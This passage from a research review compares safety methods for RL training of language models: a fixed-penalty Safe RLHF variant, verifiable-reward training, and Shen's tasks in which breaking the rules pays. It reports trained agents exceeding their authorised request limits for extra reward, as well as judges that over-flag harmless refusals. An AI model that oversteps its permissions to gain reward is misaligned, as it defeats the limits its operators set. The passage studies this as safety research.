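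### A fixed penalty and a different judge

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the Lagrange multiplier with a penalty that has a large fixed weight and applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. According to their theorem, the excess is at most ε if the weight is at least R/ε, where R is a bound on the absolute value of the reward. In practice, they use a moderate weight chosen by experiment.

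The constraint still applies to the average, but their cost model is a classifier with scores between 0 and 1, which limits how much one answer can offset another. If the limit were 0.1, offsetting one answer with a score of 1 would take nine answers with a score of 0.

Human evaluators compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. It won 54 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 59 per cent on harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. The abstract gives about 60 per cent for both. Because the method changes both the cost model and the penalty, the result can't show whether a fixed penalty beats a learned multiplier.

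Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the new cost model classed 786 as safe and the Safe RLHF cost model only 94. Human experts confirmed 714 of the 786 as safe, so the Safe RLHF cost model had wrongly flagged hundreds of harmless answers. Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to its sensitivity to words such as "dangerous", even in a refusal. A Safe RLHF cost model was much more lenient in Peng's experiments, so the prompts or the way each team converted scores into labels may also matter.

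Such errors matter more for a method like RePO because every false alarm adds to the penalty, which could teach the model to avoid harmless topics. Under an average constraint, harmless answers with low scores can offset one that the judge wrongly flags.

On 120 adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe answers and the new method gave 14. The new method's own cost model classified the answers, so this result is weaker evidence than the human comparisons.

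### Training on answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training on such verifiable rewards is unconstrained because it includes no safety term. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, published by Amazon, Cho, Song and colleagues conclude that this training preserves a model's existing safety.

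Their theory treats an answer as following one of several paths. Path r has a probability g(r) of solving the task and s(r) of being safe. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales. The change in average safety is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w]},$$

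with the covariance taken over the original model's paths. Cho and colleagues assume that success and safety are independent, which makes the covariance zero.

An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a model takes a careful path half the time and a reckless path the other half. The careful path is safe 90 per cent of the time and the reckless one 50 per cent, so average safety is 70 per cent. If both paths solve the task equally often, training leaves this average unchanged. If the careful path succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the reckless one 60 per cent, then with β = 0.5 average safety falls to 66 per cent. Cho and colleagues used values of β of 0.001 and below, at which the optimal policy would almost always take the reckless path and safety would fall to 50 per cent. Their training stops early, so it may not reach that policy.

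The evaluation covered six models and five sets of harmful requests, using two learned judges. One judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 4, and the other classifies each answer as harmful or not. On average, training lowered the harmfulness score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points. In two models trained instead by imitating worked examples, the share of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points.

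The average change was −3.2 points, but only two of the six models improved. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of the largest set of requests before training. When each set is weighted by its number of requests, which reproduces the reported average, the other four models all became slightly more harmful, by about 2.4 points on average. The clearest increase was in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose harmful share on the largest set rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. That set has 1,000 requests, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the increase.

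The contrast with imitation training is still large, but the methods also differed in how much they changed the model, and a model that barely changes will tend to stay about as safe as it was. On a set of 30 competition problems, training with verifiable rewards raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 13 to 17 per cent, or one extra problem. The two imitation-trained models reached 53 and 60 per cent.

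### When breaking the rules earns more reward

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) uses tasks that deliberately put reward in conflict with safety. Each can be completed within the rules, but some way of breaking them earns more than any permitted strategy. In one task, an AI agent completes computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit the number of requests, but the software lets it send more, and extra requests produce more work and so more reward. A program, rather than a learned judge, checks the record of actions for violations.

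Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mixtures of conflict tasks and ordinary tasks. In the ordinary tasks, the authorisation was wide enough to remove the conflict. The table shows results on held-out tasks after equal amounts of training. A profitable violation breaks the rules and earns more than the best permitted strategy could. A safe completion finishes the task without any violation. In the second task, Allocation, the agent distributes a limited resource over several periods.

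| Task | Conflict share in training | Profitable violations | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside requests | 25% | 18.8% | 70.8% |
| Outside requests | 100% | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| Allocation | 25% | 25.0% | 47.9% |
| Allocation | 100% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Before training, the model committed profitable violations in 12.5 per cent of attempts on the request task and 20.8 per cent on Allocation. The 25 per cent mixture had little apparent effect at first, but with further training the rates rose to 97.9 and 83.3 per cent, so diluting the conflict tasks delayed the violations without preventing them.

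Shen's safety training subtracts 1 from the reward of any attempt that contains a violation. This is a fixed penalty rather than a constrained method. In theory, it works if the penalty exceeds the difference between the best reward with a violation and the best without one. The comparison with ordinary training is well matched, because the starting model and algorithm are the same. These are the results on the request task, with 48 attempts per model under each level of authorisation:

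| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completions | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, wide limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Under the tight limit, the penalised model did 24 per cent less work than the model trained on task reward alone, but some of the unpenalised model's extra work came from requests it wasn't allowed to make. Under the wide limit, the penalised model did only 3 per cent less work. Shen trained one model for each condition, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between seeds.

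The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the rules. Shen continued training such a model with and without the penalty. On the request task, the penalty reduced the share of attempts with a violation from 92 to 71 per cent, which is still far above the 8 per cent in the table.

Some of the benefit carried over to new kinds of task. In one, if the rules change before the agent publishes its work, it must renew its evidence and approvals. The model trained on task reward alone completed 53 per cent of attempts safely, compared with 67 per cent before any training and 89 per cent with the penalty. When the task also involved changing permissions to use an outside service, the penalty raised safe completions only from 45 to 56 per cent, and the other 44 per cent of attempts broke a rule.
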